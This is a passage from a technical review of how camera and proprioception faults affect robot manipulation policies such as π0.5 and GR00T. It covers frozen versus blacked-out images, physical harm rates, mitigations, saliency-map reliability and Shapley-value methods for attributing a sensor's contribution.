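Freezing a camera lowered success more than blacking it out in seven of the eight comparisons, and in the eighth both rates were zero. Proprioception helped most when the scene camera was black. It helped little when images were frozen, even though it still gave the policy the hand's true position. Each row comes from a single training run, so some of the difference between versions with and without proprioception may be due to chance.

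The group tested fault timing only on the Spatial tasks, with 150 episodes per condition. In the later-onset runs, the fault began up to half a second after the gripper closed. Each entry below gives the success rate for a fault present from the start, then the rate for a fault that began after the gripper closed.

| Policy | Proprioception | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
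|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Yes | 23.3% → 66.0% | 2.7% → 6.7% | 21.3% → 77.3% | 0.0% → 69.3% |
| π0.5 | No | 12.7% → 27.3% | 1.3% → 7.3% | 0.0% → 20.0% | 0.7% → 42.7% |
| GR00T | Yes | 44.7% → 72.7% | 7.3% → 9.3% | 8.0% → 58.0% | 0.0% → 26.0% |
| GR00T | No | 32.7% → 65.3% | 0.7% → 8.0% | 0.0% → 20.0% | 0.0% → 9.3% |

As with the camera shifts in LIBERO-MAX, a late fault is usually milder. The frozen scene camera is an exception. Success was below 10% in every version, even when the freeze began after the gripper had closed, probably because the arm still has to carry the object to its destination while the frozen image shows the hand where it picked the object up. The wrist camera moves with the hand, so its view of a gripped object changes less and a frozen image stays roughly correct for longer. That could explain why, for π0.5 without proprioception, a late wrist freeze did less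 damage than a late wrist blackout (42.7% versus 20.0% success).

### Why a frozen image misleads gradually

When a camera freezes, its first repeated image is only one step old and almost correct, so the policy issues a nearly normal command. The error grows as the robot moves away from the situation in the image.

As a simplified example, suppose a robot hand starts 20 centimetres from a mug and at each step moves a tenth of the distance shown by its camera. With a working camera, it moves 2 centimetres, then 1.8, then 1.62, slowing as it approaches, and after 20 steps it is about 2.4 centimetres away. If the image freezes at the start, the distance shown is always 20 centimetres, so the hand moves 2 centimetres every time. The second step is only 2 millimetres too long, but the hand reaches the mug at full speed after 10 steps and is 20 centimetres past it after 20.

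Suh and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the real policies. They compared the direction of each movement command with its direction in a matching run without a fault, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. When the wrist camera and proprioception were frozen, the median for π0.5 fell from 1.00 during the first second to −0.10 between 2.5 and 4 seconds into the episode, so the commands were no longer consistently related to the correct direction. For GR00T, it fell from 0.99 to 0.07.

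A black image can disturb the commands immediately. Without proprioception, GR00T's median similarity under wrist blackout was 0.50 in the first second. With proprioception, it began at 0.98 and later fell to 0.76, well above the figure for freezing. But GR00T still failed in 92% of those episodes, so commands that point in roughly the right direction aren't enough to complete a task. The similarity measure also leaves out the gripper. Under blackout, the policies switched more often between opening and closing it, and without proprioception they often closed it at the start, before reaching the object.

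### The same failure rate, very different harm

A success rate counts a failed episode as zero whether the arm hovered over the table or pushed other objects around, so Suh and colleagues recorded several kinds of physical harm. They counted an episode as a disturbance if an object other than the target stayed more than 2 centimetres from its starting position for six consecutive measurements. Sustained force meant more than 100 newtons of contact force for at least five consecutive steps (a quarter of a second), and excess speed meant that at least one joint exceeded the manufacturer's speed limit. The table gives the share of 150 Spatial episodes with each kind of harm, for π0.5 with proprioception and a fault from the start.

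| Condition | Success | Other objects disturbed | Sustained force | Excess joint speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Scene black | 23.3% | 14.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Scene frozen | 2.7% | 39.3% | 36.7% | 85.3% |
| Wrist black | 21.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wrist frozen | 0.0% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 38.0% |

The robot failed most of the time whether the wrist camera image was blacked out or frozen, but it disturbed other objects eight times as often when the image was frozen. The average size of its movement commands was nearly the same in both conditions, so the difference came mainly from where the arm moved. Failed episodes run longer and leave more time for accidents, but the difference was already present within the first 105 steps, when the disturbance rates were 2.0% for blackout and 23.3% for freezing.

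The two success rates in this example still differ by 21 points. In the version of π0.5 without proprioception, a tester who recorded only success would have considered the two faults equally bad, because the policy succeeded in 0.0% of episodes with a black wrist camera and 0.7% with a frozen one. Yet sustained force occurred in 30.0% of episodes with the frozen camera, compared with 2.0% with the black one, and excess joint speed occurred in 65.3%, compared with 21.3%.

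On at least one measure, a black image did more damage than a frozen one. When the fault began after the gripper had closed, robots without proprioception dropped the target far more often with a black wrist camera than with a frozen one. For π0.5, the drop rate was 28.7% with a black camera and 6.7% with a frozen one; for GR00T, the rates were 42.7% and 6.7%. With proprioception, the differences were only 2.0 and 2.7 points, which could be due to chance.

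Proprioception can also increase harm. When the wrist camera froze at the start, π0.5 disturbed other objects in 42.7% of episodes with proprioception and 37.3% without it. With proprioception, it spent more time touching things it should have avoided.

### Two mitigations and their side effects

Suh and colleagues first tried training the policies with black frames, blacking out the image from one camera in a fifth of the training samples. The table shows the success of π0.5 with proprioception on the Spatial tasks. In the last row, they divided the black frames between the two cameras. The scene-camera and either-camera rows average two training runs, and the other rows each come from one.

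| Black frames in training | No fault | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 22.0% | 2.7% | 20.7% | 0.0% |
| Scene camera | 94.7% | 94.0% | 53.0% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Wrist camera | 93.3% | 16.7% | 0.0% | 73.3% | 30.0% |
| Either camera | 94.3% | 85.7% | 12.7% | 68.3% | 8.7% |

The gain under scene blackout shows that the remaining inputs contained nearly all the information these tasks required, but the original policy hadn't learned to work from them. Training on black frames also helped somewhat against frozen ones, but much less when either camera could go black during training. A policy that loses only its scene camera in training can learn to rely on the wrist camera throughout. If either might fail, it has to keep using both, so it remains vulnerable to an outdated image from one of them. GR00T's success with a black wrist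 camera rose from 8.0% to 93.3% after training with wrist blackout, but its success with a frozen wrist camera stayed at zero.

Training with blackouts had mixed effects on harm. Training with scene blackout reduced the share of episodes with disturbances under scene freezing from 25.3% to 6.0%. For π0.5 without proprioception, training with wrist blackout reduced the share of steps above the joint-speed limits under wrist freezing from 2.93% to 0.39%. But unwanted contact rose from 5.91% to 9.98% of steps, and the robot still completed none of the tasks.

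The group also tried training on outdated images, with and without an extra input that marked each camera's image as current or old. In tests of 50 episodes with a frozen wrist camera, the policy succeeded 2% of the time without the marker and 10% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The second mitigation needs no retraining. A VLA converts each image into embeddings, lists of numbers that the rest of the network processes. The group averaged the embeddings of normal images from each camera and substituted these averages whenever an image was completely black or identical to the previous one. The averages contain no information about the current scene, so any gain over a black frame comes only from how the missing image is represented.

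With the scene camera black from the start, this change raised π0.5's success from 22.7% to 64.7%, so missingness bias accounted for much of the original loss. With the wrist camera black, the change made almost no difference, with 35 successes in 150 episodes without it and 36 with it. When the wrist camera went black during grasping, the change reduced successes from 115 to 76. It also lowered GR00T's success when the scene camera was black.

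When the scene camera was black, the averages also made the robot more likely to disturb other objects, which it did in 13.3% of episodes compared with 6.7% without them. Suh and colleagues suggest that a black image suppresses movement, while the policy treats the average as a valid observation and acts without a current view. But when either camera was frozen from the start, the averages reduced disturbances by about 15 percentage points.

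### Ten trials on a physical arm

Suh and colleagues also ran π0.5 on a WidowX, a small physical arm, which had to put a block in a bowl. Each condition had ten trials, and any fault was present from the start. The version with proprioception succeeded in all ten trials when there was no fault, nine when the scene camera's image was black and five when it was frozen. It failed every trial when the wrist camera's image was black or frozen. The version without proprioception failed every trial when the scene camera's image was black or frozen.

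These results support the finding that the wrist camera matters most, at least for this task. They are weaker evidence that freezing is worse than blackout, because chance would produce a gap as large as nine successes against five about one time in seven. In two of the nine successful trials with a black scene camera, the arm touched something other than the block, so a trial can count as a success despite unwanted contact. Unlike the simulated arm, the physical arm didn't consistently move closer to its joint limits under freezing. Its controller limited the size of each command and kept the joints within set bounds, which may have prevented the most extreme movements.

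### When brief blank frames do more damage

Jiang (2026), in *Median Temporal Ensembling*, found the opposite order, with blank images doing more damage than outdated ones. Jiang tested a diffusion policy, which plans a series of commands by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Its task was to move a can into a bin in simulation. The policy made a new plan every two steps, and Jiang corrupted the images for two plans out of every seven. Blank images reduced success from 100% to 51%. Outdated images reduced it by at most 8 percentage points, including when the camera stayed frozen for both plans.

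The length of the fault explains much of the disagreement. Jiang's camera stayed frozen for only about four steps before a fresh image arrived. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, the commands stayed almost normal for the first 20 steps with a frozen camera and the damage came later, which is consistent with Jiang's result. A blank frame, however, differs from a policy's training images just as much on the first step as on later ones.

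The way Jiang's policy combined its plans also made brief blank frames more damaging. Each plan covers up to 15 steps, so seven or eight plans overlap at any moment, and the robot carries out a weighted average of their commands. The fault recurs every seven plans, so any seven consecutive plans include two made from blank images. Once the episode is under way, nearly every command is therefore partly based on a blank image, even though the camera works most of the time. For example, if five plans call for a movement of 1 centimetre to the right and two made from blank images call for 6 centimetres to the left, their unweighted average is 1 centimetre to the left, while the median, or middle value, is still 1 centimetre to the right.

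When Jiang replaced the average with the median and left the policy unchanged, success under the blank frames rose from 51% to 69%, recovering 37% of the loss. According to Jiang, the rest of the loss remains because a policy without a view often proposes a wrong command within the range of the good ones, which the median cannot reject. In the tests by Suh and colleagues, π0.5 and GR00T carried out five or eight commands from each plan before making a new one, so a single blank frame would have affected fewer of their commands.

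The damage may also depend on the policy and the task. Jiang's policy never succeeded with blank frames in four of every seven plans. GR00T with proprioception completed about half its tasks with a scene camera that was always black, though its wrist camera still worked. Jiang tested blank frames on only one task and one planning interval, so his result may not apply to other settings.

Even a short delay can make a policy fail if it affects every image. In a pilot test for *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark of faults in a robot's physical set-up, a constant delay of 400 milliseconds, or eight steps at 20 commands per second, reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success from 97% to 1%. After a brief freeze, the robot receives a current image and can correct its course, but with a constant delay every correction is late. The benchmark's developers removed the problem by having the robot wait for its arm to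 settle before planning again, because an old image is still accurate if nothing has moved.

Waiting doesn't help when a camera is frozen, because no fresh image arrives. In simulated LIBERO tasks, *ActFovea* (2026), a monitoring system for VLAs, restored performance when images arrived late, but when they were frozen it could only make the robot fail safely.

Suh and colleagues varied when a fault began but always let it last until the end of the episode, and Jiang tested only brief freezes. A direct test would give one policy both black and frozen images on the same task, for periods ranging from a few steps to the whole episode. If duration is the main reason their results disagree, blackout should do more damage when the fault is short and freezing when it is long.

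## How much does each sensor contribute to performance?

A sensor's contribution depends on which other sensors are working. A test that removes one sensor at a time can therefore miss an important sensor or exaggerate the role of another. The result also depends on what the tester measures. A change in the policy's commands at one moment is much easier to record than a change in return over an episode, but it poorly predicts the change in return.

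### Two measurements under one name

Researchers use the word "occlusion" for two measurements, and only the second tests fault tolerance. In the first, they hide part of a single observation and compare the policy's output with and without that part, but the robot never acts on the altered input. Repeating this across an image produces a saliency map, a heat map of how strongly each region affects the output. In the second, they hide the input for some or all of an episode, let the robot act on what it receives, and compare the returns with and without the occlusion.

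The literature on explaining policies doesn't always distinguish the two. Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and found no agreed way to classify the methods. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish a policy's behaviour (the action it takes), its outcomes (the return it earns) and predictions of those outcomes, and argue that earlier work often confused them.

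### How a saliency map is made

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, developed a widely used method for making saliency maps of policies that play video games from the screen image. For each frame, it works as follows:

1. Make a blurred copy A of the current frame I.
2. Choose a pixel and build a mask M that is strongest at that pixel and fades with distance, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels.
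3. Mix the two images into I′ = I · (1 − M) + A · M, which blurs the frame only around the chosen pixel.
4. Run the network on the original and the altered frame, leaving all earlier frames unchanged.
5. Record the saliency S = ½ Σ (zₐ − z′ₐ)², where zₐ and z′ₐ are the network's raw scores for action a before and after the blur, and the sum covers all actions.
6. Repeat for every fifth pixel in each direction and interpolate between the results.

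The frames were 80 by 80 pixels, so each map takes about 256 altered frames. The group chose blur because a grey square would add edges and a colour that weren't in the scene, causing the missingness bias described earlier.

The method detected a dependence that the group had deliberately created. They added a few "hint" pixels to the screen that encoded the move an expert would make, and trained policies to imitate the expert. Control policies received random hints. The group could not tell the two kinds of policy apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. When 31 students judged which of two Breakout policies had the more robust strategy, seeing the maps raised the share who correctly chose the control policy from 35.5% to 58.1%.

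S does not always reflect how much a blur changes the policy's behaviour. Suppose the scores for three actions are 2, 1 and 0, and the policy turns them into probabilities with a softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. If a blur changes the scores to 5, 4 and 3, S is 13.5 but the probabilities stay the same. If it changes them to 1, 2 and 0, S is only 1, but the second action becomes the most probable instead of the first.

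Leaving the earlier frames unchanged also makes the test milder than a lasting fault. The policies had memory, so they could still use what they had seen of a moving ball before the blur. After a few seconds with a blocked camera, that memory would be out of date.

### Checks on the maps

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) tested this method and four others on policies for four Atari games, with 1,000 game states each. They replaced the networks' learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. Under this test, a map that reflects what the network has learned should change substantially. The maps made with the formula above changed little when the output layer became random, although that layer determines the action. Hiding regions with black instead of blur made almost no difference.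 Scoring only the action that the policy had chosen, rather than all actions, made the maps much more sensitive to the learned weights.

Huber and colleagues also tested whether the highlighted pixels drove the network's output. They started from a frame fully obscured with either black or random pixel values, then restored 84 pixels at a time, beginning with those the map ranked as most important. With a good map, the output should recover quickly, giving a large area under the recovery curve.

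The results depended heavily on this choice. For the value that the Pac-Man policy assigned to its chosen action, maps made with black patches scored 3.08 with a black starting frame, and random maps scored 0.53. With a random starting frame, the black-patch maps scored 0.54, below the 0.85 for random maps. Maps made with grey patches scored 2.98 with the random frame but about the same as random maps with the black one. The ranking of regions may therefore depend on how the tester hides them, as it did for the image classifier that Jain and colleagues tested.

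Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, questioned what researchers infer from saliency maps. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used these maps to support claims about policies, 46 claims in all. Only three of these claims came with further or more direct experimental evidence. One popular claim was that policies for Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. The maps do highlight the tunnel, but when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks and the tunnel sideways, the highlighted area did not reliably move with them. The highlighting depended on the location, so it was not good evidence that the policy recognised tunnels.

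Atrey and colleagues measured both saliency and reward for the same policy in the game Amidar. The saliency maps often highlighted the score displayed on the screen, so the group altered that display during play, for example by fixing it at one number or replacing it with random ones. Different alterations reduced the reward by different amounts, usually because the player died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 and was statistically significant for only one alteration. The maps correctly identified an input that mattered, but they could not predict which alterations would reduce the reward most. The group concludes that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which then need to be tested with experiments like this one.

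### From a changed command to a lost return

A policy's commands can change greatly without affecting its performance. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, describe a traveller at a junction where the left and right routes are equally short. The policy turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise. The sign determines which way the policy turns, but hiding it doesn't lengthen the journey.

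A small change in a robot's commands can have a large effect if it persists. When a wheeled robot steers one degree off course, its command at any moment is almost unchanged, but after 10 metres the robot is about 17 centimetres to the side, which may be enough to hit a door frame. The frozen cameras in the experiments by Suh and colleagues had a similar delayed effect, and the commands looked almost normal for the first second.

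The two cases follow from one formula. The advantage of an action is the extra return it brings compared with the policy's normal behaviour, assuming that the policy behaves normally afterwards. The change in return caused by a fault is

J_fault − J_nominal = the expected sum of the advantages of all actions taken during the faulty episode.

Turning right at the junction has an advantage of zero, so it adds nothing to the sum, however different it is from turning left. The steering error has a slightly negative advantage at every step, and these small losses add up. The sum covers the situations the robot reaches under the fault, which are missing from a saliency map made from healthy episodes.

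A sensor can affect the predicted return without affecting the return the policy earns, so predictions are no substitute for measurements. Many reinforcement-learning systems include a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come, and Greydanus and colleagues also made maps of this estimate. Beechey and colleagues use a small grid world to show why such an analysis can mislead. The best move in every square is north, so a policy that doesn't receive its position still moves correctly. But the expected return is 8 from the lower squares and 9 from the upper ones, so revealing the vertical coordinate in a lower square changes the prediction from 8.5 to 8. An analysis of the value function therefore gives that coordinate a contribution of −0.5, although hiding it wouldn't reduce the return the policy earns.

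The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses. An optimal player always draws against a perfect opponent, so the predicted result is the same whichever squares are hidden. The analysis therefore gives every square a contribution of zero, including the two the player needs to see to block a winning line.

### What single removals miss

Measuring return solves these problems, but it doesn't determine which sensors to remove together. Lesion studies of artificial neural networks provide the clearest evidence that this choice matters. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) evolved a small network to play Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. They silenced every node and cut every connection, one at a time, and measured the score.

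The most damaging cut was to the connection from the "no action" output node back to itself. Yet silencing the whole node, which removes that connection and ten others, had almost no effect.

This happens because one input excites the "no action" node, and the node's connection to itself suppresses that excitation. When the experimenters cut the self-connection, the network chooses "no action" too often and the player stands still. If they also cut the connection from the input, nothing excites the node and the score recovers. Experimenters who cut only one connection at a time would rank the self-connection as vital and the input connection as unimportant, and would miss that the network needs the self-connection only to counteract the input. Neuroscientists have observed similar reversals in cats and people, where a second brain injury partly restored an ability that the first had removed.

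Fakhar and Hilgetag disabled parts of a network rather than sensors. Even the network's 12 inputs were features that another network had computed from the whole screen, so silencing one is not like losing a camera. But a robot could show the same pattern if its policy uses one sensor to correct another's errors, because losing only the correcting sensor may then do more damage than losing both.

If two cameras are redundant, so that either is enough for a task, removing one at a time has no effect on performance, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the robot needs neither.

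### Averaging over combinations

The Shapley value, from game theory, measures a contribution across all combinations. Let v(C) be the average return when only the sensors in the set C work. For a robot with m sensors, the Shapley value of sensor i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! · (m − |C| − 1)! / m!] · [v(C with i added) − v(C)],

summed over every set C that doesn't include i, where |C| is the number of sensors in C. The formula is easier to understand as a procedure. Start with all sensors disabled, restore them one at a time in a random order, and credit each sensor with the rise in return when it comes back. The Shapley value is a sensor's average credit over all possible orders.

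The sensors' Shapley values add up to the difference between the return with all sensors and the return with none. Interchangeable sensors get equal values, and a sensor that makes no difference in any combination gets zero. Together with a rule for combining separate games, these conditions determine the values uniquely.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the method with a parliament of 100 members, in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has two. Any two parties can pass a law, so each has a Shapley value of one third despite the difference in size. The same calculation applies to a robot that has three sensors and needs any two of them to work. Losing one sensor does not reduce its performance, but each sensor still accounts for a third of that performance.

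Researchers brought this approach to neural networks through lesion studies. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) assigned contributions to parts of the neural controllers of evolved artificial agents. Their method predicted the effects of multiple lesions significantly better than single-lesion results did. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) introduced its successor, multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*. It calculates Shapley values from the effects of many combined lesions.

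When Fakhar and Hilgetag applied it to their Space Invaders network, the "no action" node was the most influential. The connection that excited this node had a negative value, because removing the connection together with other parts raised the score on average. Cutting that connection alone had changed little, so a negative value doesn't mean the intact system would improve without the part. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to contributions that vary over time. For a robot arm, this could show whether the wrist camera matters throughout a task or mainly during the grasp.

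### Shapley values for observations

SVERL, a framework by Beechey and colleagues, uses Shapley values to divide either the probability of an action or the expected return among the features of a policy's observation. *BXRL* (2026) describes two versions of the calculation for expected return. The local version hides features in a single state and restores them afterwards, while the global version hides them in every state. A sensor that fails for a whole episode corresponds to the global version.

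A sensor's measured contribution also depends on how the method hides a feature. Beechey and colleagues average a policy's action probabilities over all the states that match the features still visible, weighted by how often the policy visits each state. This avoids impossible combinations, such as a wrist image of an empty gripper paired with joint readings from a gripper holding a mug. But it gives the policy a reasonable guess at the missing feature, which a broken sensor doesn't do. If the joint angles almost determine what the wrist camera sees, the averaging nearly reconstructs the image and the camera appears to contribute little, even though the same policy might fail when it receives a black frame.

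SVERL therefore measures how useful a feature's information is for acting well. To measure what a sensor contributes under a particular fault, the tester must calculate v(C) with that fault applied to every sensor outside C. The result differs between blackout and freezing, just as the performance losses do.

### Equal contributions, different fault tolerance

Even when the test simulates the right fault, a Shapley value doesn't measure fault tolerance. Suppose a robot has two sensors and scores 100 with both and 0 with neither. Each sensor's Shapley value is 50 whether one sensor is enough to score 100 or the robot needs both to score above 0. Losing one sensor leaves the score at 100 in the first case but reduces it to 0 in the second.

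| | Either sensor is sufficient | Both sensors are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score with A only | 100 | 0 |
| Score with B only | 100 | 0 |
| Loss when one sensor fails | 0 | 100 |
| Shapley value of each sensor | 50 | 50 |
| Interaction | −100 | +100 |

When either sensor is sufficient alone, the first one restored is credited with 100 and the other with 0. When both are needed, the first is credited with 0 and the second with 100. Each sensor is restored first in half of the orders, so its average credit is 50 in both cases.

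If each sensor fails independently in 1% of episodes, a robot that can use either sensor fails in 0.01% of episodes, and a robot that needs both fails in 1.99%. The advantage of redundancy depends on the failures being independent. If one cable serves both sensors and breaks in 1% of episodes, even the robot that can use either sensor fails in at least 1% of episodes.

The interaction in the last row separates the two cases. It is

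v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither).

A negative result means that the sensors overlap, and a positive result means that they contribute more together than separately. Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated a more general version of this measure for pairs of connections, averaged over the state of the rest of the network. The strongest positive interaction was between the two connections to the "no action" node.

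Suh and colleagues' results allow a similar calculation for a robot arm. Their π0.5 policy succeeded in 93.1% of episodes with all its inputs, 94.4% without proprioception, 28.9% with the scene camera black, and 9.1% with neither. Proprioception therefore added 19.8 percentage points when the scene camera was black, although removing it alone suggests that it contributes nothing. With these two inputs as the players and the wrist camera always on, the Shapley values are about 9 points for proprioception and 75 for the scene camera, with an interaction of −21. These figures are approximate because the version without proprioception was a separately trained policy.

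The more sensors a robot has, the less a sensor's Shapley value reflects the conditions the robot usually meets. With ten sensors, a given sensor comes last in only a tenth of the possible orders. The case where every other sensor works therefore gets only a tenth of the weight in its Shapley value, while cases where at least five others have failed get half of the weight.

### Which combinations to test

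An exact calculation needs the return for every set of working sensors, and m sensors have 2^m such sets. Three sensors have 8, ten have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million. At 100 episodes per set, ten sensors would take 102,400 episodes. If each episode lasted a minute, a single robot would have to run continuously for 71 days.

Random sampling reduces the number of episodes needed. The tester picks a random order, restores the sensors one by one, and runs an episode at each stage. Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 such orders for their Shapley values and 100 for the interactions, where each pair required several calculations. One episode per stage is enough, because averaging over many orders also averages out the random variation between episodes. For ten sensors, 100 orders take 1,100 episodes. If each episode either succeeds or fails, the standard error of each Shapley value is at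 most 10 percentage points with 100 orders and at most about 3 with 1,000.

When an observation has many features, even sampling takes a lot of computation. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers ways to approximate Shapley values for the action, the return and the predicted return. According to *BXRL*, the faster method trains a model to estimate Shapley values across many states at once, which introduces its own approximation error.

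Sampling can estimate average contributions well but still miss a dangerous combination of sensor failures. Ten sensors form 45 pairs, and each random order includes only one stage at which exactly two sensors are missing. After 100 orders, each pair has been tested about twice on average, and about five of the 45 have not been tested at all.

To find out which failures a robot can survive, it is better to test all small combinations of sensor failures directly. Ten sensors give 56 conditions (one healthy, ten single failures and 45 double failures), or 5,600 episodes at 100 per condition. The tester can reduce this number by treating sensors that share a cable, power supply or computer as one unit, as long as each sensor's individual failure is also tested. Larger combinations are worth testing when a single cause could produce them, such as mud covering every camera on one side of a vehicle.

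## Does a small performance loss show fault tolerance?

A small performance loss doesn't by itself show fault tolerance, because a policy that copes without a sensor and a policy that never used it can have the same loss. A large loss is also ambiguous, because the policy may have lost information it needed or reacted badly to a corrupted reading it could have done without. To tell these cases apart, a tester must find out how well the best possible policy could do without the sensor, and whether the tested policy acts differently when the quantity the sensor measures changes.

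### Five explanations of a small loss

If the mug-shelving arm still succeeds almost every time after its scene camera goes black, other sensors may be compensating. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) blacked out the scene camera of three policies that also had a wrist camera, and the policies still completed 43.0 to 67.3% of their tasks. When both cameras were black, success fell almost to zero, so the policies had depended on the wrist camera when only the scene camera was black.

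Memory can also make up for missing sensory input. *MemoryVAM* (2026) describes a policy that stores past observations and uses them in tasks such as a shell game, where the current image doesn't show which cup hides the object. On physical robots, it succeeded in 78.0% of trials on average, while the performance of the version without memory fell sharply whenever the image didn't show how far the task had progressed.

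A policy may lose little performance without its camera because the task doesn't require one. If the mug and the shelf are always in the same places, an arm can complete the task without camera input. Alternatively, the task may require the camera but the policy may ignore it. In that case, when the image matters, the policy performs equally badly with the camera on or off.

Finally, the policy may be repeating a memorised motion. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing that a simulated arm had to pick up. The arm still reached for the usual spot and closed its gripper on air. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. These are single demonstrations, but the group also measured success as they moved the target away from its usual position. Success fell to zero once the shift exceeded about 0.2 simulator units for OpenVLA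 and π0 (the predecessor of π0.5), and about 0.4 for π0.5.

A safety engineer hopes that a small performance loss is due to compensation or memory. An arm that doesn't need its camera will tolerate the fault only while the mug and shelf stay put. An arm that ignores its camera or repeats a motion has a problem even when nothing is broken.

### A large loss from a reading the robot doesn't need

An older experiment on simulated walking robots shows the reverse case. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, built a controller that receives no observation at all. Each joint follows a wave,

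qᵢ(t) = aᵢ · sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ,

where qᵢ is the desired angle of joint i, aᵢ the size of the swing, φᵢ its timing relative to the other joints and bᵢ its centre. The phase θᵢ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative. A search algorithm tunes these few numbers, and a computer could then calculate every command before the robot takes its first step. The motors still have a simple low-level controller that measures the joints, so only the policy is blind.

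The table compares the blind controller's average return with that of soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement-learning algorithm whose policies receive the full observation. The last column shows the blind controller's return with three times as much search.

| Simulated robot | SAC | Blind | Blind, longer search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
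| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker | 3,192 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

On the Swimmer, the blind controller beats the policy with sensors. On the Walker, it reaches 78% of SAC's return after the longer search. So a learned policy that lost every sensor and kept half its return on the Walker would do no better than this fixed rhythm.

Raffin and colleagues then corrupted only the first number in the observation, by adding noise, setting it to zero or fixing it at five. SAC's performance deteriorated quickly. But when they trained SAC with noise on that number from the start, the new policy learned to ignore it and largely avoided the damage. The robot therefore didn't need that reading to walk well, even though the original policy had come to depend on it. A tester who looked only at the large loss might have recommended a backup for an unnecessary sensor.

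None of these faults affected the blind controller, because it has no inputs to corrupt. It performed worse when the group pushed the robot at random, and it can't recover from a fall. On a physical four-legged robot with springs in its joints, it walked at 0.36 metres per second and SAC at 0.04, although SAC had been faster in simulation. SAC's poor result on the physical robot is weak evidence about sensor faults, because its policy sent jerky commands that the real motors followed poorly.

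### Splitting the loss into three parts

A short calculation separates what the task requires from how well the policy copes. Let J*_with be the highest average return that any policy could achieve on these tasks with the sensor working, and J*_without the highest that any policy could achieve without it. The measured loss is J_nominal − J_fault. Adding and subtracting the two best returns leaves it unchanged:

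J_nominal − J_fault = (J*_with − J*_without) + (J*_without − J_fault) − (J*_with − J_nominal).

The first bracket is the value of the sensor's information for the task. It can't be negative, because a policy that has the sensor can ignore it. The second bracket is how far the policy under the fault falls short of the best possible policy without the sensor. The third is the policy's shortfall when everything works. It is subtracted from the other two, so a mediocre policy can have a small loss because its performance was already low before the fault.

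In the hypothetical cases below, each policy can score up to 100.

| Policy | Best with / without sensor | Score with sensor | Score under fault | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the sensor, copes perfectly without it | 100 / 60 | 95 | 60 | 35 = 40 + 0 − 5 |
| Ignores a sensor that the task needs | 100 / 60 | 55 | 55 | 0 = 40 + 5 − 45 |
| Copes without a sensor it doesn't need | 100 / 100 | 95 | 95 | 0 = 0 + 5 − 5 |
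| Depends on a sensor it doesn't need | 100 / 100 | 95 | 20 | 75 = 0 + 80 − 5 |

The policy in the first row loses 35 points, although no policy could tolerate the fault better. The policy that ignores the sensor loses no points, but it performs worse than the first policy in both conditions.

Nobody knows the best achievable returns for a realistic task, but retraining gives an estimate. The tester trains a new policy that never receives the sensor's readings and measures its return. The best policy without the sensor must do at least as well, so this return is a lower bound on J*_without. The tested policy therefore falls short of the best by at least this return minus J_fault. The bound is loose if the new training went badly, so it helps to train several policies, choose the best one, and measure its return on fresh episodes.

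According to *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a benchmark that degrades camera input while a policy runs, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 97.0% of LIBERO episodes with both cameras and 15.3% without its wrist camera, a loss of 81.7 points. Fei and colleagues trained a version of the same network without a wrist camera, and it succeeded in 95.3%. No policy can exceed 100%, so the wrist camera's information can raise the best achievable success rate on these tasks by at most 4.7 points. When OpenVLA-OFT loses that camera, it falls at least 80.0 points short of what a policy can achieve without it. Nearly all of the loss therefore comes from how the policy reacts to the missing camera.

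The two success rates come from different groups, and the 15.3% is an average over several ways of removing the camera, including replacing its image with a constant one or with a copy of the other camera's view. These differences could shift the result by a few percentage points, but not by 80.

How useful a sensor is also depends on the test conditions. Fei and colleagues ran both versions of OpenVLA-OFT under altered conditions as well.

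| Condition | With wrist camera | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.1% | 95.3% |
| Scene camera moved | 59.7% | 16.8% |
| Lighting changed | 85.8% | 68.2% |
| Images blurred or foggy | 76.7% | 51.4% |
| Arm starts in a different pose | 37.2% | 43.7% |

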